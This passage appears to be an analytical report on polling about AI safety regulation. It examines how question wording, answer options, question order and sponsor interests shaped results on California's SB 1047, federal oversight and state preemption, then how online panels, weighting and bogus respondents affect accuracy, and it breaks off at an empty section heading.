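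By then the bill had changed. Bustamante records that Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August, removing the penalty for perjury and a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have overseen developers. The California Legislature's final text kept a Board of Frontier Models and limited the percentage-based fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Newsletter readers therefore saw a result about an earlier, stricter version of the bill.

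Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the passages on financial penalties. Her reply reasonably defends the phrase "tens of millions" but not "small startup companies". Lovely's rebuttal described the fines as they stood after the amendments, which was a little unfair because voters had answered the question earlier in August, before the amendments.

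Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said Bold Decision had asked a "push poll question". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and aimed at as many voters as possible. Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and reported its answers, so the accurate complaint is that its question was leading. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill made that complaint and was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill after such wording.

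Rosenblatt's summary reported that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy, but none of the five published questions asked whether voters had that concern. Respondents opposed the bill after reading the claim about jobs in the question. They didn't raise the worry themselves.

The bill's supporters did much the same thing. Teri Olle, director of the co-sponsor Economic Security California, told Lovely that the Chamber's poll looked like "a thinly veiled attempt to manipulate public opinion". Two weeks later, her allies at Economic Security Project Action commissioned the YouGov poll, which contained no argument against the bill. In the group's announcement, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Olle said the polling showed that the vast majority of the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate itself.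 Neither YouGov question was about trust, though the announcement did cite a Binder finding on distrust of technology companies, rounding 66% up to "over two-thirds".

### Dates, amendments, samples and neutral answers

A change in public opinion probably doesn't explain the contradiction. AIPI finished its second survey on 5 August and Bold Decision began its poll on 9 August, so support would have had to fall 37 points in four days and then recover almost completely by mid-September. The bill didn't change between the two polls either. FastDemocracy's timeline dates the Assembly's floor amendments to 19 and 22 August, so voters in both polls were judging the July version.

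The amendments also seem to have made little difference to public support. In AIPI's early August poll, 56% wanted the Frontier Model Division to stay in the bill and 16% wanted it removed. Legislators removed it, and support for the bill was 62% in the joint September poll, compared with 65% before. With samples of this size, a three-point change could easily be chance. Voters were probably reacting to the poll's description of the bill, since few people follow changes to a single clause.

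Sampling differences probably explain little of the gap between the polls. AIPI and Bold Decision each interviewed about a thousand Californians online, and the sampling error on the difference between their results is around six points. Bold Decision surveyed only likely voters, but so did the joint poll. Rosenblatt doesn't describe how Bold Decision recruited or weighted its respondents, so its sample may have been skewed, but hardly by enough to produce a 37-point gap.

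The best evidence that the wording mattered most is an unplanned comparison between two polls that described the bill in almost identical sentences. David Binder Research interviewed Californians by phone and online in May, using the state's voter file, while YouGov interviewed a national online sample in September. Despite these differences, support was 77% in Binder's poll and 78% in YouGov's, and strong support was 55% and 54%.

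Neutral options explain one apparent disagreement. YouGov's second question asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign", the result behind the co-sponsor's headline. AIPI had asked Californians nearly the same question in July with a "not sure" option, and only 52% wanted Newsom to sign, while 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises AIPI's figure to 79%. The same adjustment doesn't reconcile the Chamber's poll with the other two, because opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to two among its respondents who took a side.

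So wording can turn a clear majority for an AI safety bill into a plurality against it, within a week and in the same state. How much each phrase contributed is unknown, because nobody ran a split-ballot experiment on the bill. Unlike AIPI's question, Bold Decision's mentioned an agency and startups, left out the bill's purpose and the supporters' case, and came after a question about jobs. AIPI's late August poll also found 70% support, up from 59% in July, even though both polls opened with the same sentence. Differences of ten points between these polls therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

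The Chamber's and AIPI's respondents also agreed in a sense, because someone can consistently want safety tests for the most powerful AI and dislike fining small startups. SB 1047 would have required the tests and, in practice, left small startups alone. The 28% is therefore a poor measure of support for the bill, but a useful warning of how voters might respond if they heard only the opponents' description.

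### The question both sides agreed on

After critics attacked AIPI's earlier polling, AIPI director Daniel Colson drafted new questions with Ball. Their poll asked about the bill in three ways.

The opening question described the bill's requirements, gave one argument from each side and asked respondents whether they supported or opposed it. Support led 62% to 25%. Respondents then considered a longer set of arguments, including the opponents' points that AI law should focus on current harms and that long-term risks are a national matter. After that, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Finally, respondents read who supported and opposed the bill, along with new arguments about burdensome rules and startups, and the split narrowed to 48% against 33%, with 19% unsure.

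The 14-point drop may overstate how much support for the bill fell, because the last two questions asked which side people agreed with more, and a person can back a bill while being unsure who has the better case. Most of the first drop went to the undecided rather than to the opponents. Still, support was softer than "62%" implies, since the majority shrank below half within one questionnaire. AIPI's headline used the most favorable of the three ratios, about 2.5 supporters to 1 opponent, which had fallen to about 1.5 to 1 by the last question.

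The final drop came from Democrats, whose agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% once the poll named people on each side. Republicans' agreement went from 46% to 47%. The politicians named against the bill were both Democrats: Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, was named as a supporter. This is the pattern we would expect if Democrats took their cue from Pelosi, but the poll introduced the names together with new arguments, so we can't tell how much of the drop the names caused.

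Ball's involvement made a visible difference to the opposing case. In the joint poll, 28% sided with the opponents' arguments, compared with 16% in AIPI's July and August polls, where those arguments included the charge that supporters were fear-mongering. An accusation about motives is easy to reject, and an opponent writing his own side's case would probably not lead with it.

The joint poll and the Chamber's poll also differed on who should regulate. The Chamber's respondents, asked straight after the SB 1047 question, preferred federal to state regulation by 51% to 25%. That matched what CalChamber (2024) had argued since April, that AI safety should be handled federally. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Both results can be true, since many people would like Congress to act and would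 accept state rules if it doesn't. GBH reports that in Massachusetts in 2026, a majority of voters also wanted their state to lead on AI safety standards instead of waiting for others. A lobbyist who cites only the Chamber's result to argue for preemption leaves out what voters want when Congress has passed nothing.

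## How does question wording change support for AI rules?

Measuring the effect of a single phrase requires a split-ballot experiment, and nobody ran one on SB 1047. Schuman and Presser ran many of the classic split-ballot experiments in the 1970s and found that a question's format, arguments, answer options and place in the questionnaire can all change the result, sometimes by 20 points.

An AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 shows the same effects. *AI Toplines* (AIPI, 2026) gives the wording of every question, eight of which are about federal oversight of advanced AI.

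| Question number | Choice (condensed) | Oversight | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Support or oppose government experts testing models for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| 12 | Support or oppose a formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| 13 | Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| 14 | Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
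| 15 | Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| 16 | Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 26 | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 31 | Support or oppose a bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 71% | 13% | 16% |

Oversight won on every question by at least five to two, so the direction of opinion in this poll doesn't depend on the wording. The reason for the 19-point range is less clear. The AI Policy Institute attributes it to split-sample experiments, but its crosstabs (AI Policy Institute, 2026) show about 1,007 people answering every question from 15 to 30, and the toplines don't mark a smaller sample for the other five questions. The same people therefore seem to have answered all eight questions, and the range combines the effects of wording with real differences between policies. For example,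 government experts testing models (59%) and companies testing their own (71%) are separate proposals.

### Agreeing with statements

Schuman and Presser asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. A second group was given the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% picked individuals and 54% picked social conditions. The agree/disagree format therefore added about 14 points to the share blaming individuals but only about 3 to the share blaming social conditions.

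The effect is well established. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) cites more than five decades of research on how acquiescence distorts answers. In 1974, the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, compared a statement about women in politics with a balanced choice question. The format changed the answers, and generally did so again in 1982, according to *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988).

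AIPI's highest figures come from this format. In its June poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Another 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, but someone who accepts the risk and doesn't want Congress involved can't answer that accurately. AIPI presented none of the three statements with an opposing argument. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Part of the difference is probably due to the condition in AIPI's statement, "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which even an enthusiast for superintelligence can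 accept.

Acquiescence also lets both sides quote the same survey. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Voters agreed by 35% to 21% with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that the country must clear away red tape to help its companies win, and by 38% to 18% with OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI's enormous benefits. Yet 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 71% called AI either concerning or a big threat.

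Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) allows a rough estimate of the effect on an AI question. The group, which campaigns on children and technology, polled 1,022 voters about a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. When asked directly, 59% opposed the plan. But 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 22-point gap reflects both acquiescence and the statement's loaded phrasing. Subtracting 22 points from AIPI's 86% would still leave almost two-thirds in favor of an off switch, though that figure is imprecise.

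### Arguments before the question

Schuman and Presser found that adding "or do you oppose it?" to a question had little effect on answers, while adding a substantive counterargument often changed them. A balanced question therefore has to include an objection that opponents would make themselves.

AIPI wrote that its central questions presented regulation along with the counterargument. Question 31 does this by mentioning slower innovation and too much government control, but question 26, which produced the 78% figure, does not. Its guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but no drawbacks. The alternative would leave AI systems unregulated and hold only their users responsible for illegal activity, which few companies would choose as the best case against regulation.

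Background information can also influence answers, although its effect on support for regulation may be small. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its energy costs, or nothing. They measured beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5, from an average of 42. The positive text raised belief by about 21 points and lowered support for regulation by a statistically insignificant 4. Attributing the text to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

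The experiment was about environmental rules, so it can't show how a text about bioweapons would affect support for AI safety regulation. It suggests that people's factual beliefs about AI shift more easily than their support for regulating it. Some of that difference may be due to the topic, since the positive text raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points.

### Choosing between two options

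AIPI's June poll asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Many of them presumably ranked guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last.

A pause campaigner could cite the 63% and an AI company the 21%, and both would be quoting AIPI accurately. AIPI interpreted the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as a call for prohibition, and that interpretation is the more plausible one.

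Support for keeping new data centers out of one's community changed in the same way, from 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative had AI guardrails. The AI Policy Institute claimed "majority support" for the regulated data center in its announcement, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), but the figure was 47%, a plurality.

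The announcement also claimed that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. That question offered only a regulated data center or an unregulated one. When voters could refuse the data center, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and 54% of Republicans accepted it. The guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, so some of the 19-point drop may be unrelated to AI safety.

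### People with no opinion

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Later experiments with other invented issues suggested that people often gave such opinions because they felt pressure to answer, which depends on how the question is asked and how interviewers treat "don't know" responses.

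Few voters know much about real AI bills either. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) found that 34% of registered voters in Massachusetts had heard nothing about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI, and 47% had heard "not very much". When asked next about such a proposal, 75% supported it, 13% opposed it and only 12% had no answer. The question described the proposal, so respondents had something to judge, unlike people asked about an invented law. But the 75% is a first reaction to a two-sentence description, given before respondents had heard from opponents.

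Leaving out a "don't know" option inflates both sides, which is especially misleading when many people are undecided. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for a network of technology executives, asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national AI policy and separate policies in 50 states "even if neither is exactly right". Respondents had to pick one, and 71% picked the national policy. In another poll from the same month, 24% of voters were unsure whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

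### Earlier questions

In 1980 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. About 55% said yes when this question came first, but about 75% said yes when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, because most people then felt bound to apply the same rule to both sides.

Question order may have affected AIPI's results. In the published order, the first of the eight oversight questions drew the least support (59%), and the last two drew the most (78% and 71%). If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had read repeatedly about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control before reaching the last two. But the later questions also described different policies, so order may not be the cause. Order may also have affected AIPI's question about whether people are more excited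 or concerned about AI. On that question, 56% chose concern, and it was listed 24th, after six of the eight oversight questions.

TechNet's poll is a more direct test because respondents answered the same question twice. In between, they considered claims that a patchwork of state laws would hurt startups, create fewer jobs, weaken national security and help China. Only one of these questions mentioned an argument for state rules. Support for a single national policy rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet used the 75% as its headline figure. The gain was small, but earlier questions, one about a national standard and three about international competition, may already have influenced the first answer.

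### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two pollsters asked Americans similar questions about whether AI does more good than harm, and got very different answers. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 adults about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Half agreed that these have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. In May 2026, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* asked 1,000 people whether "the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", and 35% agreed while 37% disagreed. Opinion may have soured over those seven months, but Second Raven also asked only about things people use, while Verasight asked about "AI", which can also mean layoffs, surveillance or a rogue machine.

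Second Raven used an AI interviewer to ask respondents what they had been thinking about. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, and 36% had considered effects on society. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among those who considered society, 31% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven inferred that public opinion of AI will worsen as more people consider its social effects. The survey can't support that prediction, because people chose how to interpret the question. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think of its harms to society. A split-ballot version would ask a random half of the sample to consider their own use of AI and the other half to consider its effects on the country.

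Terms in safety questions are just as open to interpretation. AIPI acknowledged that its item on an "off switch" did not specify a mechanism. Its report lists possibilities including control over specialised chips, cutting off access to a deployed model, and turning off a data center's power. Someone who supports an off switch because they imagine unplugging a machine may not support a licensing system for computer chips.

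### Stating what a rule would cost

A poll question that mentions only the benefits of AI rules measures whether people like those benefits. Opponents of the rules most often warn about falling behind China, and several pollsters have included that drawback in their questions.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. In a March 2025 survey, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. The article gives neither the percentages nor the exact wording, so readers can't tell how much the China argument reduced support. Measuring that would require asking a random half of the sample the same question without the argument.

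*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a similar preference in October for safety measures over winning the AI race. Voters might give more weight to losing the race if they could see what it meant for them. Their view also depends on how much they value the lead, and survey results on that vary with the response scale. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 34% chose "somewhat important". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported a majority that Pew did not find, which a lobbyist could cite, but it used a scale from 0 to 10 on which the analysts had to decide which numbers meant "crucial".

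### Preemption polls

Polls on preemption show most clearly how the answer options can determine the result. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary* (2026), a December 2025 executive order called for a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state AI laws. Shortly before, Republican leaders in Congress had considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Three organisations published or conducted polls on the issue within a week.

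| Poll | Choice (condensed) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Add a ten-year bar on state AI regulation to the budget bill | 59% oppose |
| Institute for Family Studies, released 21 November 2025 | Add a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| TechNet, 22–24 November 2025 | One national AI policy or 50 states mandating their own | 71% national, 29% states |
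| Demand Progress, 24–25 November 2025 | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% unsure |
| Demand Progress, later in the same survey | A federal minimum that states may add to, or a single national standard | 53% minimum, 34% single standard, 13% unsure |
| AIPI, June 2026 | States set their own rules, states may not regulate, or states regulate until Congress legislates | 20% own rules, 16% may not, 50% until Congress, 14% unsure |

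Voters in TechNet's poll preferred a national policy by more than two to one, but *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found a majority for state laws at almost the same time. Both samples were large, so chance can't explain the difference. TechNet didn't tell people that a national policy might stop their state from enforcing its own laws. It also didn't offer a federal minimum that states could add to, which 53% of Demand Progress' respondents preferred. Someone who wanted that arrangement could easily have chosen "a single national development policy" in TechNet's poll. TechNet's respondents agreed, by 70% to 13%, that national standards can still let states address their own residents' concerns.

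Opponents of preemption also used wording that favored their side. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported opposition to "adding a provision to a military spending bill", which people can dislike as a legislative trick whatever they think about state AI laws. The institute also claimed majorities against it "across parties", but only 43% of Trump voters were opposed. In a later question that didn't mention the military bill, Toscano and Stone found that 62% thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes, which suggests that the procedure wasn't the main reason for the opposition.

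Half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose the middle option, which lets states regulate AI only "until Congress passes federal legislation". Both sides can count these voters as supporters. On its website, the institute added them to the 20% who would let states set their own rules and concluded that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead add them to the 16% who would bar states from regulating and conclude that 66% want state rules to end once Congress has acted. The second conclusion fits the option's wording at least as well as the first.

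Demand Progress' results contradict that second conclusion. Its final question asked whether states should keep the power to add rules after Congress set a minimum standard, and 56% said yes. By then respondents had considered a party fight over the military bill, and Democrats had answered several questions that named Donald Trump as a main backer of preemption. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to support state laws at the start, and the gap was 23 points on the choice between a federal minimum and a single standard. The number of respondents also fell from 2,257 to 1,468 during the survey, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

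Voters therefore oppose blocking states from regulating AI while Congress has passed no law. Polls disagree on whether voters want states to keep that power after a strong federal law passes, so a lobbyist can pick a poll that supports either answer.

### Polls by interested sponsors

Anthropic paid for the Massachusetts poll and, according to GBH, has wanted tighter government control of AI than many rival developers do for years. The poll's wording favors that position. One question offered a choice between companies ensuring safety "without government interference" and the government overseeing companies whose models "create serious risks", and respondents chose oversight by 59% to 23%. The main question on the proposed law listed chemical, biological and nuclear harms and gave no argument against the law.

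Some evidence in the poll counts against dismissing it. Voters didn't approve of everything, since a state fund for AI innovation got 50% support and 31% opposition. The pollster interviewed people drawn from the state voter file, named its sponsor and published every question. Its summary, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, accurately reports at least 77% support for each of nine specific rules. GBH's article mistakenly gives an average of 56%, which is the share who *strongly* supported the least popular rule, fines of up to $1 million.

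Most people in the poll accepted catastrophic risk as a reason for rules once the pollster raised it, but few raised it themselves. When voters who were more concerned than excited about AI explained why in their own words, 32% mentioned jobs and the economy, and only 15% gave answers in the category that included AI taking over, misuse and abuse of power. These open-ended answers make the poll weaker evidence of public worry about catastrophe.

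The questions also didn't mention that an AI company favored such rules. That might matter, because Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% think industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies and 9% think they mainly protect the public. In Anthropic's own national survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, a result that is more credible because it is unflattering to the company.

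Critics of the industry also commission leading questions. The Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported a poll of 637 likely voters in the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman negotiating a federal AI bill. It found that 63% opposed her "efforts to weaken" laws on catastrophic risk. The question used the group's own description of the negotiations, which Trahan would presumably dispute. Another question linked her position to executives who had funded President Trump's ballroom and campaign, so it measured attitudes to Trump at least as much as attitudes to AI.

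TechNet's press release changed the meaning of a poll question by dropping the word "national". Voters had agreed, by 68% to 15%, that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet (2025) reported that voters thought these authorities "should not set security standards". A voter could agree that Ohio shouldn't set national security policy and still want Ohio to require AI companies to secure their models.

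### Which conclusions survive

People prefer government rules to leaving AI to companies under almost every question wording. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports asked voters to choose between government regulation and letting the free market decide, and regulation won by 64% to 26%. Most advocates of regulation would have described the alternative less favorably. Demand Progress found that 86% favored minimum national safety standards before release, while 7% favored letting developers decide. Verasight found 80% support for a federal power to block risky systems. The clear exception is the California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047, whose question left out the bill's purpose.

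Support for AI rules goes beyond general support for regulation. Demand Progress asked the same people whether they worried more about too much or too little regulation, both of AI and of business in general. On AI, 68% worried more about too little and 21% about too much. On business, 44% worried more about too little and 45% about too much. Among Republicans, 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI, but only 25% worried more about too little regulation of business.

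The majority in favor of AI rules ranges from just under 60% to almost 90%, depending on the proposal and question format, so a ten-point difference between two polls with different questions is not evidence that opinion has changed. Support for a ban on more powerful AI is even less stable, and so is the public's general mood about AI. In a March 2026 survey (Blue Rose Research, 2026), 57% thought AI was moving too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% pessimistic.

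International rules have majority support only with some wordings. AIPI's June poll found 55% in favor of working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% against, after presenting an argument that mentioned China. Support was lower than for federal oversight, where AIPI's reported range started at 59%. Voters in the May poll by Fox News (2026) split almost evenly on international coordination. Fox asked about regulation in general, while AIPI named cyberattacks and bioweapons that cross borders, and this more specific wording may explain why AIPI found a majority.

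## Who answers the polls, and are the respondents real?

Even a well-worded question about AI rules measures only the opinions of the people who answer it. Pollsters increasingly find those people online, through probability panels or opt-in panels, and the two attract different respondents.

### How panels recruit and weight their members

American pollsters usually build a probability panel by drawing home addresses at random from the Postal Service's nearly complete list and mailing invitations to the people who live there. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* explains that nobody can sign up for Pew's panel. But the people invited can still decline. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the 5,854 panel members selected for the survey took part, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who ignored the first invitation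 or later left the panel, was 3%.

Opt-in polling companies find volunteers through online adverts and websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, some polls use a single panel and others buy respondents from a marketplace that pools many sources. Pollsters often set quotas, such as a fixed number of women under 30, so the sample resembles the population on a few basic traits.

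Both kinds of poll then need weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. Suppose graduates make up 50% of respondents but only 35% of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 60% of graduates and 70% of other people want more AI regulation, weighting raises overall support from 65% to 66.5%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center weights its AI surveys by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region.

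Weighting can't correct for a trait that the pollster leaves out. If people who distrust computers avoid online surveys at every age and level of education, the respondents will be more comfortable with technology than the public is, and adjusting for age and education won't fix it.

### What the margin of error covers

Weighting also makes a sample less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. Pollsters express this loss as the design effect, the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of its results compared with a simple random sample of the same size. In the example with graduates, the design effect is the average squared weight, (0.7² + 1.3²)/2, or 1.09. Annenberg's first 2026 survey had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, so its answers were only as informative as those of a much smaller simple random sample:

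$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1330}{1.68} \approx 792$$

The margin of error for a result near 50%, at the usual 95% confidence level, is then:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{792}} \approx 0.035$$

The margin of error for Annenberg's full sample is 3.5 percentage points, or 2.7 if the design effect is ignored. Annenberg interviewed the sample in two halves, each with a margin of about 5 points. For the 115 independents, the margin is about 12 points if the design effect was the same for them.

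The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not leading wording, dishonest answers or differences between people who respond and people who don't. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a poll want stricter rules, but only 60% of those who never answer do. With a 3% response rate, the true figure would be just over 60%, yet the pollster would report 70% with a margin of a point or two. In an opt-in poll, nobody knows each person's chance of being in the sample, so the margin is meaningful only if weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else.

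To measure such errors, Pew put the same questions to 29,937 adults in June and July 2021, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and official records, on subjects such as work, health and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

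So a low response rate doesn't ruin a carefully weighted probability panel, at least on matters that can be checked against government records. There is no official record of how many people want AI companies to test their models, so the accuracy of polls on that question is harder to establish. The probability panels did worse than some opt-in samples on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. All three overstated it by 8 or 9 points, whereas two of the opt-in samples came within a point. Voters seem more willing than nonvoters to join survey panels, and Pew's adjustments for voter registration and volunteering don't seem to correct for this fully.

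Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys, but Pew partly agrees with them, acknowledging that some badly weighted probability polls were far off in recent elections. Pew says the two methods can give similar results when a pollster needs only adults' overall opinion on a subject such as presidential approval. *Who are the online panelists*, which uses a large probability survey to describe the people who join online panels, also accepts that a particular opt-in poll may come close to a high-quality one. But readers can't tell in advance which opt-in polls will do so.

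### Asking online volunteers about AI

People who volunteer for online surveys probably use new technology more than other people do, which matters more for a poll about AI than for one about farm subsidies. In 2023, the German research institute GESIS compared 1,768 people recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts with 800 recruited from a national probability survey. Its *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) reports that regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the advert group.

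GESIS also calculated the average relative difference between the two groups across all the answer options. It was 37% for ChatGPT use and 15% for four statements about AI's benefits and dangers. People who join a survey panel through a social media advert evidently differ from the other group more in how they use AI than in what they think of it.

Opt-in panels also differ from each other. *The Great AI Awareness Divide*, by the survey sample supplier EMI Research Solutions, reports that awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 20% on one panel to 62% on another. A pollster who switched panels between two surveys could mistake that difference for a change in public awareness.

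This problem affects measured support for regulation less than other AI results. In Annenberg's summer survey, the share of heavy AI users who said there was "too little" regulation was only five points below the share of all adults. Heavy users were much more positive than adults overall about AI's likely effect on the country.

### Careless and bogus answers

Some respondents are real but don't answer truthfully. Pollsters call them bogus respondents: people who rush through surveys to collect the reward, often saying "yes" or "approve" to whatever comes up. If *p* is the true share of people who would say yes, *b* the bogus share of the sample, and *y* the share of bogus respondents who say yes, then:

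$$\text{observed} = (1-b)\,p + b\,y$$

The error is therefore *b*(*y* − *p*), which grows with the distance between the honest answer and the bogus one. If 10% of a sample is bogus, the results look like this:

| True share saying yes | Observed, if half of bogus respondents say yes | Observed, if 90% of them say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 70% | 68% | 72% |

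Bogus answers nearly double the measured support for a fringe view but barely change the figure for a large majority view. Many bogus respondents would therefore have little effect on an opt-in poll's finding that 70% want safety tests for AI, but they would undermine a finding that a tenth of the public would support sabotaging data centers.

*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) gives an early estimate of the share of bogus respondents, which Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports as 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents. The paper also found that bogus respondents could shift approval ratings by several points. The two findings are consistent: if 7% of a sample is bogus and 90% of those respondents approve of a president, a true rating of 40% becomes 43.5%.

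In Pew's 2021 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, on topics from smoking to workers' compensation, as did 15% of those who gave their age as under 30 and 19% of those who identified as Hispanic. On the probability panels, the figure was 1% or 2% in every group. Pew suspects that some bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes another experiment, in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

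The same analysis covers a December 2023 opt-in poll that made headlines because 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel a month later and got 3%. The formula implies that at least about 18% of the young sample must have been bogus to turn 3% into 20%, even if every bogus respondent agreed.

The poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, against 23% on Pew's panel. Bogus respondents could explain the whole gap only if they made up at least 32% of the young adults polled. Otherwise, the samples must also have differed in some other way. This is a reason to distrust opt-in polls on AI, particularly their results for young or Hispanic adults, even when the national figure looks reasonable.

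### Screening out bad answers

Pollsters try to remove bogus respondents before publishing, and Pew tested three ways of doing this on an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults in November 2024. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) describes the three methods, which were trap questions that catch people who aren't reading, a commercial prescreening system called Sentry, and matching respondents to a national voter file. The researchers then checked how often the remaining respondents agreed with everything, how good their written answers were, and whether they favoured the first option listed.

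Pew Research Center found that trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of agreeing with everything, although they removed far fewer people than prescreening or matching respondents to a voter file. Trap questions and prescreening also reduced the tendency to pick the first option on a question about immigration. Matching made both problems worse and increased the overall error, because it removed real, attentive respondents who weren't in the voter file.

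Another approach is to run a small probability survey alongside the opt-in one. *How Machine Learning and a Parallel Probability Sample Can Help*, from the polling firm SSRS, describes using the probability sample to train software to spot opt-in cases that look wrong. This costs more than trap questions, but it lets the pollster compare opt-in respondents with people who could not sign themselves up.

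### Survey answers written by AI

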